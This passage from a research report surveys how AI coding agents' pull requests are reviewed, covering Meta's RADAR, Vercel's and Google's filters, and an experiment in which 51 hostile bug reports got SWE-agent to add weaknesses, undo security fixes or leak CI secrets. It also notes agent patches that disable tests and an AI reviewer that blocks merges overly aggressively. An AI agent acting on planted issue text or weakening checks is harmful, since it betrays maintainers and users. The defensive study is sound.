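| Only the author, or the person who ran the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
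| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

How often agents' pull requests get independent review depends on whether the person who ran the agent counts as a reviewer. If we treat the agent as the author, that person does count, and 65.5% of agents' pull requests had an independent reviewer, compared with 48.0% of people's. If we treat the agent as a tool, that person is reviewing their own work, and the agents' figure falls to 25.4%, about half the figure for people. Under GitHub's approval rules, that person's approval doesn't count.

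The stricter view seems better for judging trust. Someone who asked for a patch may well understand the problem best, but they may also share the agent's misunderstanding of it, especially if both relied on the same inaccurate GitHub issue.

Other studies also found that a second person was less likely to check agents' pull requests than people's. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) covers 1,059 agent and 953 human pull requests opened in five repositories in the first half of 2025. Someone other than the author approved 35% of the agents' pull requests and 53% of the people's. Of those approved, 95% of the agents' and 96% of the people's were merged. Soualhi and Suleiman studied outside contributors, who need someone else to merge their work. People reviewed 63.6% of these contributors' agent-written pull requests and 82.7% of their human-written ones.

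A project can review a larger share of its pull requests and still spend less attention on each line. In Agarwal and colleagues' sample, half of the agents' merged pull requests had no review comments, compared with 38% of people's. The median time to merge an agent's pull request rose from about 20 minutes in May 2025 to two or three hours in early 2026, but people's took about eight hours. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, studied leading open-source AI projects up to June 2026 and found that the projects were producing more code while people were writing fewer review comments per line.

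### When agents change the checks

Soualhi and Suleiman focused mainly on pull requests that change both a program and the tooling that builds, tests or installs it, such as the CI configuration. These made up only about 4.5% of agents' merged pull requests, but they deserve more care than most because a patch that changes the CI configuration along with the program can pass without meeting the project's previous checks. For instance, a mistaken change could stop some of the tests from running.

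In the two datasets that Soualhi and Suleiman used, projects merged between 43% and 56% of agents' pull requests without review by another person, in a median of under 31 minutes. The pull requests that people did review had median merge times between about 16 and 50 hours.

The two datasets conflict on whether agents' pull requests are reviewed more often when they change the build or test machinery as well as the program. In AIDev, the review rate was 47.5% for changes to the program alone and 53.1% for changes to both. In the other dataset, the rates were 52.5% and 36.2%. Both datasets covered popular projects in the same two months, so even the direction of a result can depend on how researchers collected the pull requests. For people's pull requests, the rate was steady at 72% to 73%.

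### Why projects merge or reject agents' work

When Li and colleagues collected the curated pull requests, projects had merged 71.5% of them and closed 21.6% without merging, while 6.9% were still open. In *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review*, Nachuma and Zibran (2026) found that projects merged 82.6% of Codex's pull requests, but only 53.8% of Devin's and 43.0% of Copilot's.

People use the agents differently, so these figures can't be used to rank them by skill. Copilot normally opens its pull request before anyone has seen the code. Developers run Codex themselves, and some may read its patches and discard the bad ones before opening a pull request. That would also help explain why projects decided on half of Codex's pull requests within an hour but took a median of 13 hours for Copilot's.

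In *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026) found that the same account had opened and merged 77.5% of agents' merged pull requests and 57.6% of people's. They warn that an agent could write and merge a patch without independent oversight. Many of these cases are probably less serious. Codex works under the developer's own account, as Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) note in *Who Finishes the Job?*, so if a developer read Codex's patch and merged it, the record would still show one account doing both and no second person involved.

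Nachuma and Zibran also found that, of the features they examined, having at least one review was the most strongly associated with a merge. Large changes were less likely to be merged, as were pull requests where someone rewrote the branch's history during review, which makes it harder for reviewers to see what has changed. They found no clear link between adding tests and being merged once they controlled for the other features.

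A review may help a patch get merged, but reviewers may also choose to review patches that already look promising. Yoshioka and colleagues found that each extra reviewer comment went with 2.8% lower odds of a merge for an agent's pull request, but 2.7% higher odds for a person's. (The odds are the number merged divided by the number not merged.) A likely explanation is that reviewers write more when an agent's patch needs a lot of correction.

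None of these patterns shows why a maintainer rejected a particular patch. For *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) read 717 closed pull requests from projects with at least 500 stars. Two people classified each one from its comments, test results and history. They sorted the 353 rejections as follows.

| Reason for rejection | Pull requests | Share |
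|---|---|---|
| The agent's patch failed, for example in tests or according to a reviewer | 126 | 35.7% |
| The project's workflow, for example a duplicate, an inactive pull request or a trial run | 110 | 31.2% |
| No visible reason | 117 | 33.1% |

A rejection is weak evidence that an agent wrote bad code. The visible evidence supports counting only about a third of rejections as agent failures, though the share could be as high as two thirds if every unexplained rejection was one. Microsoft's .NET team closed many of its agent pull requests because nobody had reviewed them in time, which has little to do with the quality of the code.

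The reasons for rejection varied by agent. Peralta and colleagues found a clear failure in 48% of Codex's rejections but only 24% of Devin's, where workflow reasons were more common. Judging the two agents by rejections alone would mean blaming Devin for many decisions in this sample that had other causes.

Nachuma and Zibran read 60 pull requests, half of them merged. The most common problem among the 30 unmerged ones was disagreement over design, with ten cases, and in another seven the agent had not finished the job. CI was the main problem in only two. Tests can't determine whether a change suits a project, and maintainers raised the same kind of objection to SWE-bench patches that passed every test.

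A merge is as hard to interpret as a rejection. Of the 364 merged pull requests that Peralta and colleagues read, 288 (79.1%) showed neither a revision in response to a reviewer nor changes made by a reviewer. In 28, the agent revised its work after feedback, and in another 28 a reviewer added commits. The evidence for the other 20 was unclear. In one pull request for primer/view_components, a library of interface parts, a reviewer corrected Copilot's code and merged it without sending it back, so anyone counting merges would credit Copilot with the reviewer's corrections too.

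Reviewers asked for revisions or changed the code themselves in 29 of Copilot's 49 merged pull requests, but in only one of Codex's 167. The public record does not show why. Codex's patches may have needed less work, developers may have corrected them before opening the pull requests, or perhaps nobody looked closely.

Tests in a merged patch can also make it seem better checked than it is. *Merged, Not Measured* examines agents' fixes for slow code. In most of the fixes that came with tests, the tests also passed on the unfixed code, so they couldn't show that the program had become faster.

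### Security-related changes

Siddiq and colleagues looked separately at changes meant to prevent or fix security problems. They searched the curated subset for words such as "vulnerability" and "password", then checked the 2,598 matches by hand. Just under half, 1,293, were about security. One replaced a version of a library that had a known vulnerability. Another fixed a flaw that could redirect a website's visitors to an attacker's address.

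Projects merged 61.5% of the agents' security pull requests that they had decided on, and 77.3% of the others. The median time to a decision was 3.9 hours for security pull requests and about seven minutes for the rest. Security pull requests also drew more than twice as many comments on average. Siddiq and colleagues concluded that people examine agents' security work more carefully than their other work.

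Much of the difference in merge rates disappears when we compare pull requests of similar size. Siddiq and colleagues measured size by the number of words in the description, the only measure they had for every pull request.

| Length of description | Security changes merged | Other changes merged |
|---|---|---|
| Under 36 words | 86.4% | 84.6% |
| 36 to 69 words | 86.3% | 84.1% |
| Over 69 words | 53.4% | 60.2% |
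| All | 61.5% | 77.3% |

Projects merged security changes about as often as other changes in the two groups with shorter descriptions. The merge rates differed clearly only in the group with the longest descriptions, by 6.8 percentage points. But that group contains three quarters of the security changes, compared with 29% of the other changes, and projects merge pull requests with long descriptions less often whatever the type of change.

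The mix of agents also widens the overall gap in merge rates between ordinary and security pull requests, which at 15.8 points is larger than the gap for any single agent. Codex wrote most of the ordinary pull requests but relatively few of the security ones, and projects merged about 86% of its work in both groups. The gap was 3.7 points for Devin, 5.9 for Copilot and 15.0 for Claude Code, though Claude Code wrote fewer than 70 of the security pull requests.

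Projects seem to take longer to decide on security changes. Among pull requests with long descriptions, the median time to a decision was 16.5 hours for security changes and 5.7 hours for others. Some of that time may have been waiting, but security changes also drew more comments, which suggests that people spent at least part of it reviewing.

Siddiq and colleagues also found 634 security-related pull requests by people. Projects merged 79.2% of them, 17.7 points above the agents' rate. They read this as a sign that reviewers are especially wary of agents' security changes. The comparison is weakened because they did not adjust it for size, and because the human pull requests came from 198 repositories while the agents' came from 520. The merge rates also don't show whether the merged changes were secure.

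### Fixes after a merge

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues studied how often agents' pull requests needed fixing after they were merged. They used 6,774 merged agent pull requests and 5,044 human ones from AIDev, all from projects with at least 500 stars.

For each patch, the researchers looked for a later pull request that the same project had merged within 30 days, that AIDev labelled as a fix, and that changed at least one of the same files. They ignored files that change with almost every patch, such as lists of software versions. Because two patches can change the same file for unrelated reasons, two of the researchers read 50 pairs and decided whether the later patch repaired the earlier one. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged the remaining 4,716 pairs. When one of the two researchers rechecked a sample, 54 of the 60 fixes that the model had identified were real.

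Of the 4,505 agent pull requests with a full 30 days of later history, 22.9% had a candidate fix, but only 4.5% had a verified one. Counting fixes by shared files alone would have overstated the rate about fivefold.

To compare agents with people, the researchers limited both groups to the same period. Of the agents' 2,012 merges, 74 (3.68%) had a verified fix, compared with 95 of the 4,063 merges by people (2.34%). Within projects that had both, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39), so the true difference could be small or more than twofold. The absolute difference is roughly one or two extra fixes per hundred merges.

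The comparison allows for differences between projects, but not for the size or difficulty of each change. It also counts only faults that somebody noticed, so a project that watches its agents' work more closely than its people's will find more faults in the agents' code, even if it is equally good. The rates are best read as minimums, because the search also missed fixes that took more than 30 days or changed only other files.

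Microsoft found no such gap in .NET, but it counted only reverts, so it missed faults that later patches fixed. Its engineers had also revised many of the agent's patches before merging them.

The agent that wrote the original patch also opened 69.6% of the verified fixes. People opened 27.4%, and other agents or bots opened the remaining 3.0%. Copilot opened 95% of the fixes to its own work, and Codex opened 59% of the fixes to its own. People opened 89% of the fixes to people's merged work.

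"The same agent" here means the same product, probably in a new session with no memory of the earlier one. The figures also don't show who noticed the fault. A user may have reported it, and a maintainer may have assigned Copilot again to fix it. But agents wrote every commit in 76% of the fixes they opened, excluding Codex, whose commits aren't marked as agent-written.

The amount of review before a merge was a poor predictor of which patches would need fixing. Across all projects, patches that later needed a fix had received slightly less review, but within a single project they tended to have received more. A pull request with ten times as many review comments and verdicts as another in the same project had 2.4 times the odds of a later fix, and one with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds. Review is unlikely to have caused the faults. Difficult patches probably take more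 attempts, attract more comments and still go wrong more often.

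## Google, Meta and Vercel: automatic filters before and instead of human review

On public projects, a person may or may not read an agent's patch, and often no rule covers this. Google, Meta and the web-hosting company Vercel use software to choose which patches a person has to read. Google's filters withhold patches that are probably wrong, and a developer reviews the rest. Meta and Vercel look for patches that are probably harmless and merge them without review. A mistake by Google's filters wastes some of a developer's time or hides a good patch, while a mistake by Meta's or Vercel's can let a bad patch reach users.

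### Google's repair agent

*Evaluating Agent-based Program Repair at Google* (Rondon, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested an agent called Passerine on 178 bugs that Google's developers had already fixed. Passerine works in a loop like SWE-agent's and has five commands: search the code, read a file, edit a file, run tests and finish. It used Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google has since replaced several times, and made 20 separate attempts at each bug.

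People had reported 78 of the bugs, and automatic tools the other 100. Of those 100, 50 came from sanitizers, which check a running program for faults such as memory errors, and 50 from a tool that looks for tests whose results depend on the order in which they run. The researchers compared the patches that passed the tests with the human fixes, and counted a patch as correct if it had the same effect as the human fix.

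| Source of the report | Bugs | With a patch that passed the tests | With a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanitizers | 50 | 78% | 62% |
| Test-order tool | 50 | 68% | 24% |
| People | 78 | 25.6% | 17.9% |

The gap was widest for the test-order bugs because their tests were the weakest. Each bug's test ran only the order that had originally failed, so a patch could pass by fixing that order and leaving the others broken. The tests for human-reported bugs were stricter, since a developer had written or changed them for the fix and Passerine had no access to them.

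Passerine did much worse on human reports, partly because they contained less information. Reports from the automatic tools normally include a way to reproduce the fault. Among the bugs it failed to fix, Passerine edited the right file in 53.8% of its attempts on machine-reported bugs, compared with 3.5% on human-reported ones. In about two thirds of the failed attempts at human-reported bugs, it never ran a test. In one, it tried to ask for more context but had no way to contact anyone.

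Google's bug reports also give an agent fewer clues than SWE-bench issues do. About 60% of SWE-bench issues contain at least two words that look like names from the code, compared with 18% of a sample of 2,000 Google bugs. Google's human-written fixes were larger and changed more files. An agent's SWE-bench score may therefore be a poor predictor of how it would do inside a company.

In the table's percentages, a bug counts as fixed if any of the 20 attempts succeeded. A developer who received all 20 patches would not know which one to trust, and for most human-reported bugs none of them would be right.

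### Withholding doubtful patches

In *Abstain and Validate*, Cambronero, Tufano and colleagues (2025) added two filters to Google's agent, which by then used Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the first, a smaller model reads the bug's title and description, but not the code, and predicts whether the agent will succeed. If it puts the probability of success below 50%, the agent skips the bug. The model's instructions favour reports that describe the problem clearly, point to the code at fault and probably need only a small change. The researchers wrote these guidelines after reading 50 other bug reports.

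The second filter checks each finished patch in four steps:

1. It builds the program and runs the tests that directly depend on the changed files.
2. It discards the patch if the last test that the agent itself ran had failed.
3. A language model reads the bug report and the original versions of the files that the agent edited, then writes a description of what a correct fix should do.
4. In a second call, the model compares the patch with that description and gives a verdict, from which the system calculates a confidence score.

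Google can accept every patch with a positive verdict, or only those whose scores are in the top quarter or top tenth. The researchers tried these settings on 174 human-reported bugs, again with 20 attempts per bug. They counted a patch as successful if it passed a test the agent had not seen.

| Filters | Bugs left | Patches that passed the hidden test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 174 | 11% |
| Bug filter | 39 | 21% |
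| Bug filter and a positive verdict | 33 | 29% |
| Bug filter and a score in the top quarter | 25 | 35% |
| Bug filter and a score in the top tenth | 12 | 53% |

At the strictest setting, a developer would see a successful patch about half the time (53%) instead of one time in nine. The 53% is a rough estimate because only 12 bugs were left. It also counts a patch as successful if it passed a test. In the Passerine study, 20 of the human-reported bugs had a patch that passed, but only 14 had a correct one.

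The filters also rejected many successful patches. Without the filters, the agent produced at least one successful patch for 47 of the 174 bugs. Judging from the success rates that Cambronero and colleagues report, only about 17 of those 47 bugs got past the first filter. Used alone, the second filter would show developers 54% of successful patches at its most lenient setting and 16% at its strictest. Google accepted this loss because it wanted developers to trust the patches they did see.

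In one case, the filter wrongly accepted a patch for an app that displayed amounts of money. A user had asked for the decimal places to disappear when a customer chose to spend points. The report did not mention other cases, but a person would probably assume that the decimals should stay there. The human fix removed them only where points were involved, while the agent changed a shared setting and removed them everywhere. The model's description of a correct fix missed the same distinction, so the filter passed the patch. A second model is a weak check on the first if both rely on the same incomplete bug report.

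Google also used the patch filter in a live trial on 198 null pointer bugs, crashes caused by using a reference that points to nothing. The agent made up to five patches for each bug. The system removed those that failed the filter and picked the most common of the rest, and the code's owner decided whether to accept it. The researchers later judged the patches that no owner had reviewed. They found 38% of the patches that passed the ordinary tests acceptable, compared with 62% of those in the top tenth by score.

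The filter helped less when the bug report came with a good test. For 50 sanitizer bugs, it raised the share of acceptable patches from 50% to 62%. But a developer who instead looked at four patches that had passed the reproduction test had a 74% chance of seeing at least one acceptable patch. For data races, where two parts of a program use the same data at once, the filter gave slightly worse results than the test alone. Cambronero and colleagues suspect it accepted patches that ended the race with a lock but made other code wait too long.

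### How RADAR merges a patch

In 2018 Facebook required an engineer to approve every fix from SapFix. The company, now called Meta, has since built RADAR, a system that can merge a patch without human review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes the system and the backlog that led to it. In one year, the amount of code in the average human-written change roughly doubled, and the number of changes per developer rose by 51%. AI agents accounted for more than 80% of that rise. The share of changes that someone reviewed within a day fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting.

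RADAR first checks whether a patch is eligible, based on who or what wrote it. Some automatic tools make the same mechanical change throughout Meta's code, such as replacing an old function call with a new one. People vet each of these tools once, and its patches then skip the later AI checks. Patches from language models get individual checks.

Many of these come from RACER, an agent that follows stored instructions called runbooks for jobs such as deleting unused code. RACER merges about 3,000 patches a week, and people request no revisions to 59% of them. A runbook qualifies for RADAR only if its patches from the past 60 days caused no production incidents (faults that disrupt a live service) and led to few reverts or human rejections. It must also have enough merged patches to judge it by. Meta permanently blocks some runbooks, including those with "test" in their names, to prevent software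 from changing the testing system without human supervision.

A human author must hold a suitable job or have a record of recent contributions, and must also belong to a team that responds to faults in its own code. Interns must wait 60 days.

RADAR then applies fixed rules. It sends a patch to a human reviewer if the patch touches open-source code, code covered by US corporate accounting law, or code that needs a special review. For patches written by people, it also checks the CI results and looks for forbidden phrases and file types.

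The next check is the Diff Risk Score ("diff" is Meta's word for a patch). Meta says the score comes from a version of its Llama language model, trained further to predict whether a change will cause a production incident. Meta first used it to relax code freezes, periods such as the holiday shopping season when teams stopped all changes to avoid outages. During one event in 2024, developers merged more than 10,000 changes that a freeze would have blocked, with little effect on live services.

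RADAR uses the score as a ranking. At the 5th percentile, only the 5% of patches with the lowest predicted risk can continue. The usual limits depend on the source:

| Source of the patch | Individual AI review | Limit on the risk score |
|---|---|---|
| Vetted mechanical tool | No | None |
| RACER runbook on the approved list | Yes | Lowest 50% |
| Other AI tools | Yes | Lowest 20% |
| Person | Yes | Lowest 5% |

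Each organisation within Meta can change these limits. Adams and colleagues mention one that set such a loose limit for automated patches that the score hardly filtered them, and relied on the next stage instead.

In that stage, a language model reads the code and sorts each change by type. It treats removing unused code, adding log messages, editing documentation and adding tests as safe. Warning signs include bugs, major restructuring and security faults such as a login bypass. Any warning sign sends the patch to a person, and the model must also rate its confidence at 8 or more out of 10. Counting new tests as safe is questionable, because Microsoft found that its agent sometimes wrote tests that treated a bug as correct behaviour.

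Automated patches that also pass RADAR's final validation checks merge after a set delay, during which a person can still reject them. Meta limits how many patches each runbook can merge in a day, from 10 up to 2,000 for runbooks with the best records. When a person's patch gets the first of two levels of clearance, the author can merge it at once and a colleague reviews it afterwards. If the patch also meets a stricter standard, RADAR cancels that review. The author can still ask for a human reviewer at either level.

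### RADAR's safety record

By the time of the study, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 patches and merged 331,720 of them, peaking at about 25,000 reviews in a day. RADAR's patches were reverted at a third of the rate of other patches and caused production incidents at a fiftieth of the rate. Adams and colleagues conclude that Meta can reduce its backlog this way without making its products less safe.

These figures don't show that replacing the human reviewer was safe. RADAR picks patches because they look unlikely to cause trouble, so they should cause less trouble whoever reviews them. The risk score alone could produce a large gap. Adams and colleagues give the example of a setting that flags the riskiest 10% of patches and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. Suppose that 10 in every 1,000 patches cause an incident:

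| | Patches | Patches that cause an incident | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as risky | 100 | 6 | 6% |
| Not flagged | 900 | 4 | 0.44% |

The unflagged patches cause incidents at less than a thirteenth of the rate of the flagged ones, even if people review all 1,000 with equal care. RADAR then filters out patches that touch sensitive code, come from unproven tools or raise concerns in the AI review, which should widen the gap.

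The comparison does not control for any of this, because Adams and colleagues did not match patches by size, purpose, author or risk score. Their statistical test shows that the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but they acknowledge that Meta did not assign patches to RADAR at random and that other differences may explain the results. A fairer test would take patches that RADAR was ready to merge, send a random half to human reviewers, and compare what happened to the two halves.

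The rates may also understate the risk of the patches that RADAR merged. Adams and colleagues calculated them over all the patches RADAR reviewed, including about 204,000 that it did not merge, and some of those may never have entered the code. If all the reverts and incidents came from patches that RADAR merged, the rates per merged patch would be 1.6 times as high. They would still be lower than the rates for other patches, with the revert rate just over half as high and the incident rate about a thirtieth as high.

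A footnote offers more direct evidence on whether human review would have made a difference. Experts at Meta examined the incidents by hand and, as far as the wording makes clear, judged that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. But the experts worked for the company that built RADAR, and it is hard to judge in hindsight what a reviewer would have noticed.

Meta also tried raising the limit on the risk score from the 25th percentile to the 50th, after which RADAR approved 60.31% of eligible patches. Adams and colleagues report that approvals rose and safety did not suffer, but they give no approval rate from before the change. Their revert and incident rates cover the whole rollout, so they don't show whether the patches the change newly let in, those between the 25th and 50th percentiles, did worse than the ones below. Meta was also changing its rules and models over the same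 period.

RADAR saved time. The paper's main figure for this is a fall of "over 330%" in the median time to finish a patch, but a time can't fall by more than 100%. The figure may mean that patches with human review took over three or four times as long. The paper also reports that median review time was 35% lower.

### Vercel's classifier

Vercel used a simpler filter and made a better comparison. *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* (Phamous, Taylor and Dodds, 2026) describes a repository that holds the company's marketing site, documentation, sign-up pages and customer dashboards. The repository receives more than 400 pull requests a week, and until recently a person had to approve each one.

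Vercel found that more than half of those approvals had no comments, and that reviewers approved 18% of the pull requests in under five minutes. Developers still waited an average of 29 hours for a pull request to merge after marking it ready.

Vercel now has a Gemini model label each pull request as high or low risk, using its title, description and code changes. Changes to logins, payments, stored data, security or infrastructure count as high risk and need a human reviewer. Changes to page styling, documentation and tests usually count as low risk. The model has to quote lines from the patch before it gives a label, so that it bases the label on the code and not just the title. Regardless of the model's label, a pull request that changes 100 or more files counts as high risk, and some parts of the code need their owner's approval.

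For about three weeks, Vercel only recorded the labels while it improved the model's instructions. It then showed the labels to its engineers, who could report mistakes. In the last phase, an agent began to approve low-risk pull requests, although authors could still ask for a human review. Vercel had decided beforehand to stop the experiment if reverts rose to three times their usual rate of 1.7%.

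Of the low-risk pull requests, 671 merged without a human review, and Vercel reverted none of them. People chose to review another 513, and Vercel reverted two of those (0.39%). Both groups had the same label, so this comparison removes much of the selection that makes Meta's figures hard to interpret. Some remains, because authors may have asked for a review when they were unsure about a change. The difference of two reverts is also very weak evidence that the groups differ, because if the two had fallen at random among the 1,184 pull requests, both would have landed in the reviewed group about 19% of the time.

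Vercel concluded that skipping review had made no measurable difference. A large increase in reverts is unlikely, since the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the unreviewed group's revert rate is 0.6%. But a very expensive fault that occurs once in several thousand patches could easily be absent from a group of 671.

The reviewed group also provides a check on Meta's claim. Vercel reverted these low-risk pull requests at less than a quarter of its usual rate for the whole repository, though people had reviewed both. Choosing low-risk patches was apparently enough to produce a larger drop in reverts than Meta reports for RADAR, but this estimate is rough because it rests on two reverts.

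The only rollback linked to an incident during the experiment involved a change to how the site redirected visitors. The classifier had labelled the change high risk, so it went to a human reviewer, who missed the fault and approved it.

Vercel's reviewers had more time for risky patches once they no longer had to approve the others. Each reviewer's load fell from 13 pull requests a week to just over five. The wait for a first review of large, high-risk pull requests fell from 24.7 hours to 9, and the share of high-risk reviews that raised a security concern rose from 6.3% to 27.2%. But people still approved about 12% of high-risk pull requests with hardly any review, about the same share as before.

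The classifier labelled 92% of security changes as high risk and the other 8% as low risk. The rule about code owners may have stopped some of the low-risk ones from merging unread. A missed security change is much more serious than a missed change to a button's colour, but a revert rate counts them equally.

### PyTorch's GreenLight

Meta and Vercel first used their filters on their own products, where most authors are employees. PyTorch, an open-source machine learning library that Meta originally developed, takes contributions from the public. Meta's rules exclude open-source code from RADAR, but PyTorch has now built its own version.

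PyTorch (2026) announced plans in a May playbook to rebuild RADAR in the open. Many of the project's pull requests already came from AI tools, and it said it did not have enough human review. At the time, it did not accept unreviewed AI-written code in its main repository. It asked people to read every line their agents wrote and to answer reviewers' questions themselves. It said the new tool was meant to speed up pull requests that were already easy to review, without lowering the standard for merging.

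The playbook limits automatic approval to maintainers who could already approve changes to the affected files, because "RADAR is predicated on trust of the author". Pull requests from anyone else would still need human review. InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026) reported in November that the tool, now called GreenLight, was in use and could approve pull requests from PyTorch's maintainers.

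This goes further than the project's earlier automation. PyTorch's *mergedog* (2026) describes a tool that took a pull request after a maintainer had approved it, dealt with simple CI failures, and left the final merge command to a person. GreenLight lets software give that approval. As with Copilot's approvals, a maintainer who used an agent to write the patch may then be the only person who has read it.

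*PRs NOT Welcome* (MacManus, 2026) describes other open-source projects where agents sort incoming contributions, reproduce the bug, write a fix and review it, then hand it back to a person to merge. One is Vercel's AI SDK, a library for building AI applications, which had more than 1,000 open issues and almost 800 open pull requests by late June.

PyTorch has also had trouble setting the strictness of an AI reviewer. In October one of its developers, Edward Yang, wrote on the PyTorch developers' blog that Claude had been "overly aggressive" in reviewing code, and published advice on when a problem should block a merge. Too many objections send work back to the people the reviewer was supposed to help, but relaxing it too far lets through patches that a maintainer would have refused.

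### Review in proportion to risk

The argument for these systems begins with a shortage of reviewers, which Microsoft's .NET team also faced. Requiring a person to approve everything doesn't make anyone read more carefully, and Vercel's unexplained approvals suggest that many reviewers were already skimming. If a company can't review every patch properly, it makes sense to focus on those where a mistake would do the most damage. More products can now do part of the reviewing. GitHub lets Copilot approve pull requests, and Smith (2026), in *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck*, reported that Anthropic had released a set of agents for reviewing them.

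Meta's risk score predicts incidents, not how useful a review would be. A review is worthwhile when it reduces the expected damage by more than the reviewer's time is worth. Review may do little for a risky patch if its fault would appear only under heavy traffic, as may have been true of the incidents that Meta's experts examined. It may do more for a patch with a low risk score, for instance if a reviewer would notice that the patch solves the wrong problem.

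Incidents and reverts also miss many of the faults that reviewers look for, such as the poor code quality that METR's maintainers objected to. A poorly written patch can run for years without causing an outage while making every later change slower. The revert rate may also be low partly because fewer people read the code and notice its faults. Review teaches developers about each other's code, and some of that learning is lost when patches skip it. Adams and colleagues recognise this loss but think it is small at present, because the patches that RADAR handles are unlike those people usually discuss. They expect this could change as RADAR takes on more.

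The harder objection is that Meta's risk score may miss deliberate harm. Meta trained it to predict production incidents, which are mostly accidents. Someone who hides a weakness in a program wants the program to keep running normally, so the patch may cause no incident until somebody exploits the weakness, and perhaps none that Meta would trace back to the patch. The past incidents used for training may therefore include few or no such cases. An attacker can also try to make a patch look routine so that it gets a low risk score.

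Besides the risk score, Meta uses an AI reviewer to look for security faults and fixed rules to keep some sensitive code out of RADAR. These checks could stop a harmful patch that the score had ranked as safe. But the published revert and incident rates don't show that they would, because nobody has reported testing RADAR with deliberately harmful patches. Researchers have run such tests on other filters.

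Vercel prepared for attacks on its classifier. The model can't run code or open files, and can return only one of two labels. If it fails or gives an invalid answer, the pull request goes to a person. Vercel removes invisible characters from the text before the model reads it, because they can hide instructions. It never automatically approves a first-time contributor's work, and it tests each new version of the classifier against three kinds of prompt injection. But Vercel also cites research in which attacks succeeded at least 71% of the time against each of 12 published defences.

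According to Vercel, the worst result of a successful attack would be the automatic approval of one low-risk pull request. This understates the danger, because an attacker would try to make the classifier label a risky patch low-risk, so the pull request that merged could be harmful. The rules on code owners and large changes would still apply, and they are the stronger protection because text in the patch can't override a fixed rule.

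All three systems also depend on trusting the author of a change, and a repair agent makes it less clear who that is. PyTorch's playbook describes maintainers using many agents at once to work through bugs on its issue tracker, where the public can post. If an agent opens a pull request through a maintainer's account, as agents did at Bashi AI, a check on the author will show a trusted maintainer, even though a stranger may have written the issue that influenced what the agent did.

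## An experiment with 51 hostile bug reports

In *Adversarial Bug Reports as a Security Risk*, Przymus, Happe and Cito (2026) tested how much harm a stranger can do to a project by writing issues for its repair agent. They wrote 51 hostile issues for copies of well-known Python projects, gave the issues to an agent, and ran its patches through the checks that GitHub offers to ordinary projects. The agent wrote a patch for every issue, and 46 of the patches did what the attacker wanted.

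### An attacker who can only write issues

The attacker in this experiment is an outsider with a GitHub account who can only post an issue. They can't change the project's code, tests or CI, or dictate the patch, and they haven't tampered with the model. If the code is public, they can also read it first, which helps them write a convincing report. Requiring an account doesn't keep attackers out, because they can create or buy false identities.

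An attacker could also put harmful code directly into a pull request, but maintainers tend to review code from strangers closely. They scrutinize issues less, and an attacker can write issues for many projects at once with little effort. If the agent acts on a hostile issue, the harmful code arrives in a pull request from the project's own agent.

Przymus and colleagues list three things a project has to protect: its code, its CI environment with any passwords and keys stored there, and the computing budget and reviewers' time spent on repairs. An attack that wastes the budget or the reviewers' time can succeed even if nobody merges the patch.

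The experiment assumes that no one selects which issues reach the agent. By contrast, only users with write access can normally start GitHub's own agent, according to Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent*. But a project can automate that step, and a maintainer who assigns issues without reading them closely adds little protection.

### The set-up

The researchers copied Django, Flask, Requests, pip and scikit-learn into an isolated GitHub workspace so the experiment would not affect the real projects. They wrote the issues to look like developers' own reports. Thirteen were meant only to waste effort, five by getting the agent to do work unrelated to the project and eight by asking for plausible but pointless changes. The other 38 were meant to compromise security. Ten were designed to make the agent write test code that would leak secrets or run an attacker's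 commands in CI, 14 to make it add a weakness to the program, and 14 to make it undo an earlier security fix.

The repair agent was SWE-agent, running Claude Sonnet 4 with a limit of $2 per issue. It led the SWE-bench Verified ranking when the study began in 2025. The researchers automatically turned each patch into a pull request, which went through GitHub's CI, a CodeQL scan and a Copilot review. They also ran every issue through a set of input filters but sent it to the agent regardless of the result, so they could measure each check on all 51 cases.

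A security researcher and a penetration tester (someone who tests systems by trying to break into them) then reviewed the issues and patches together and decided whether each patch had achieved the attacker's goal.

### From the issue to the tests

The table shows the results by aim. The filter column shows results for the most successful input filter, and the Copilot column counts patches on which at least one comment mentioned security.

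| Attacker's aim | Reports | Aim met | Filter flagged the issue | Copilot commented on security | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated work | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pointless changes | 8 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Leak secrets or run commands in CI | 10 | 10 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Add a weakness | 14 | 10 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| Undo a security fix | 14 | 13 | 6 | 8 | 9 |
| Total | 51 | 46 | 24 | 30 | 35 |

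The overall success rate of 90% includes the 13 reports that aimed only to waste effort. That aim is easy to meet, since almost any patch costs money to produce and takes time to read. Of the 38 reports that threatened security, 33 (87%) succeeded.

One of the 14 reversals concerned a 2025 security fix in the part of Django that strips HTML tags from text. Llama Guard 4, a filter made by Meta, rated the bug report harmless, and a language model judged it suitable for automatic repair. SWE-agent then removed the protection. The pull request's automatic checks passed, CodeQL reported nothing, and Copilot hid three comments because it had low confidence in them.

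SWE-agent does not first check whether an issue deserves a patch. It produced a plausible patch even for a vague request to undo recent changes, with hardly any reason given.

Przymus and colleagues attribute the high success rate to how closely the reports resembled good honest ones, with details that helped the agent find the right code. *What Makes a Good Bug Report for an AI Agent?* (Khatib, Mathews and colleagues, 2026) makes this plausible. It compared 27 features of bug reports with the results of 87 agents on 433 issues from SWE-bench Verified, and found that suggested fixes were among the features associated with successful repairs. A project could tell its agent to ignore suggestions from strangers, but the agent would probably then fix fewer real bugs.

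In 35 of the 51 cases, the patch caused no new test failures, so the tests could have flagged at most 16. Running the tests is also dangerous when the test code itself is harmful, as it was in the ten CI attacks, because the harmful code runs before the test passes or fails.

### Filtering issues by their text

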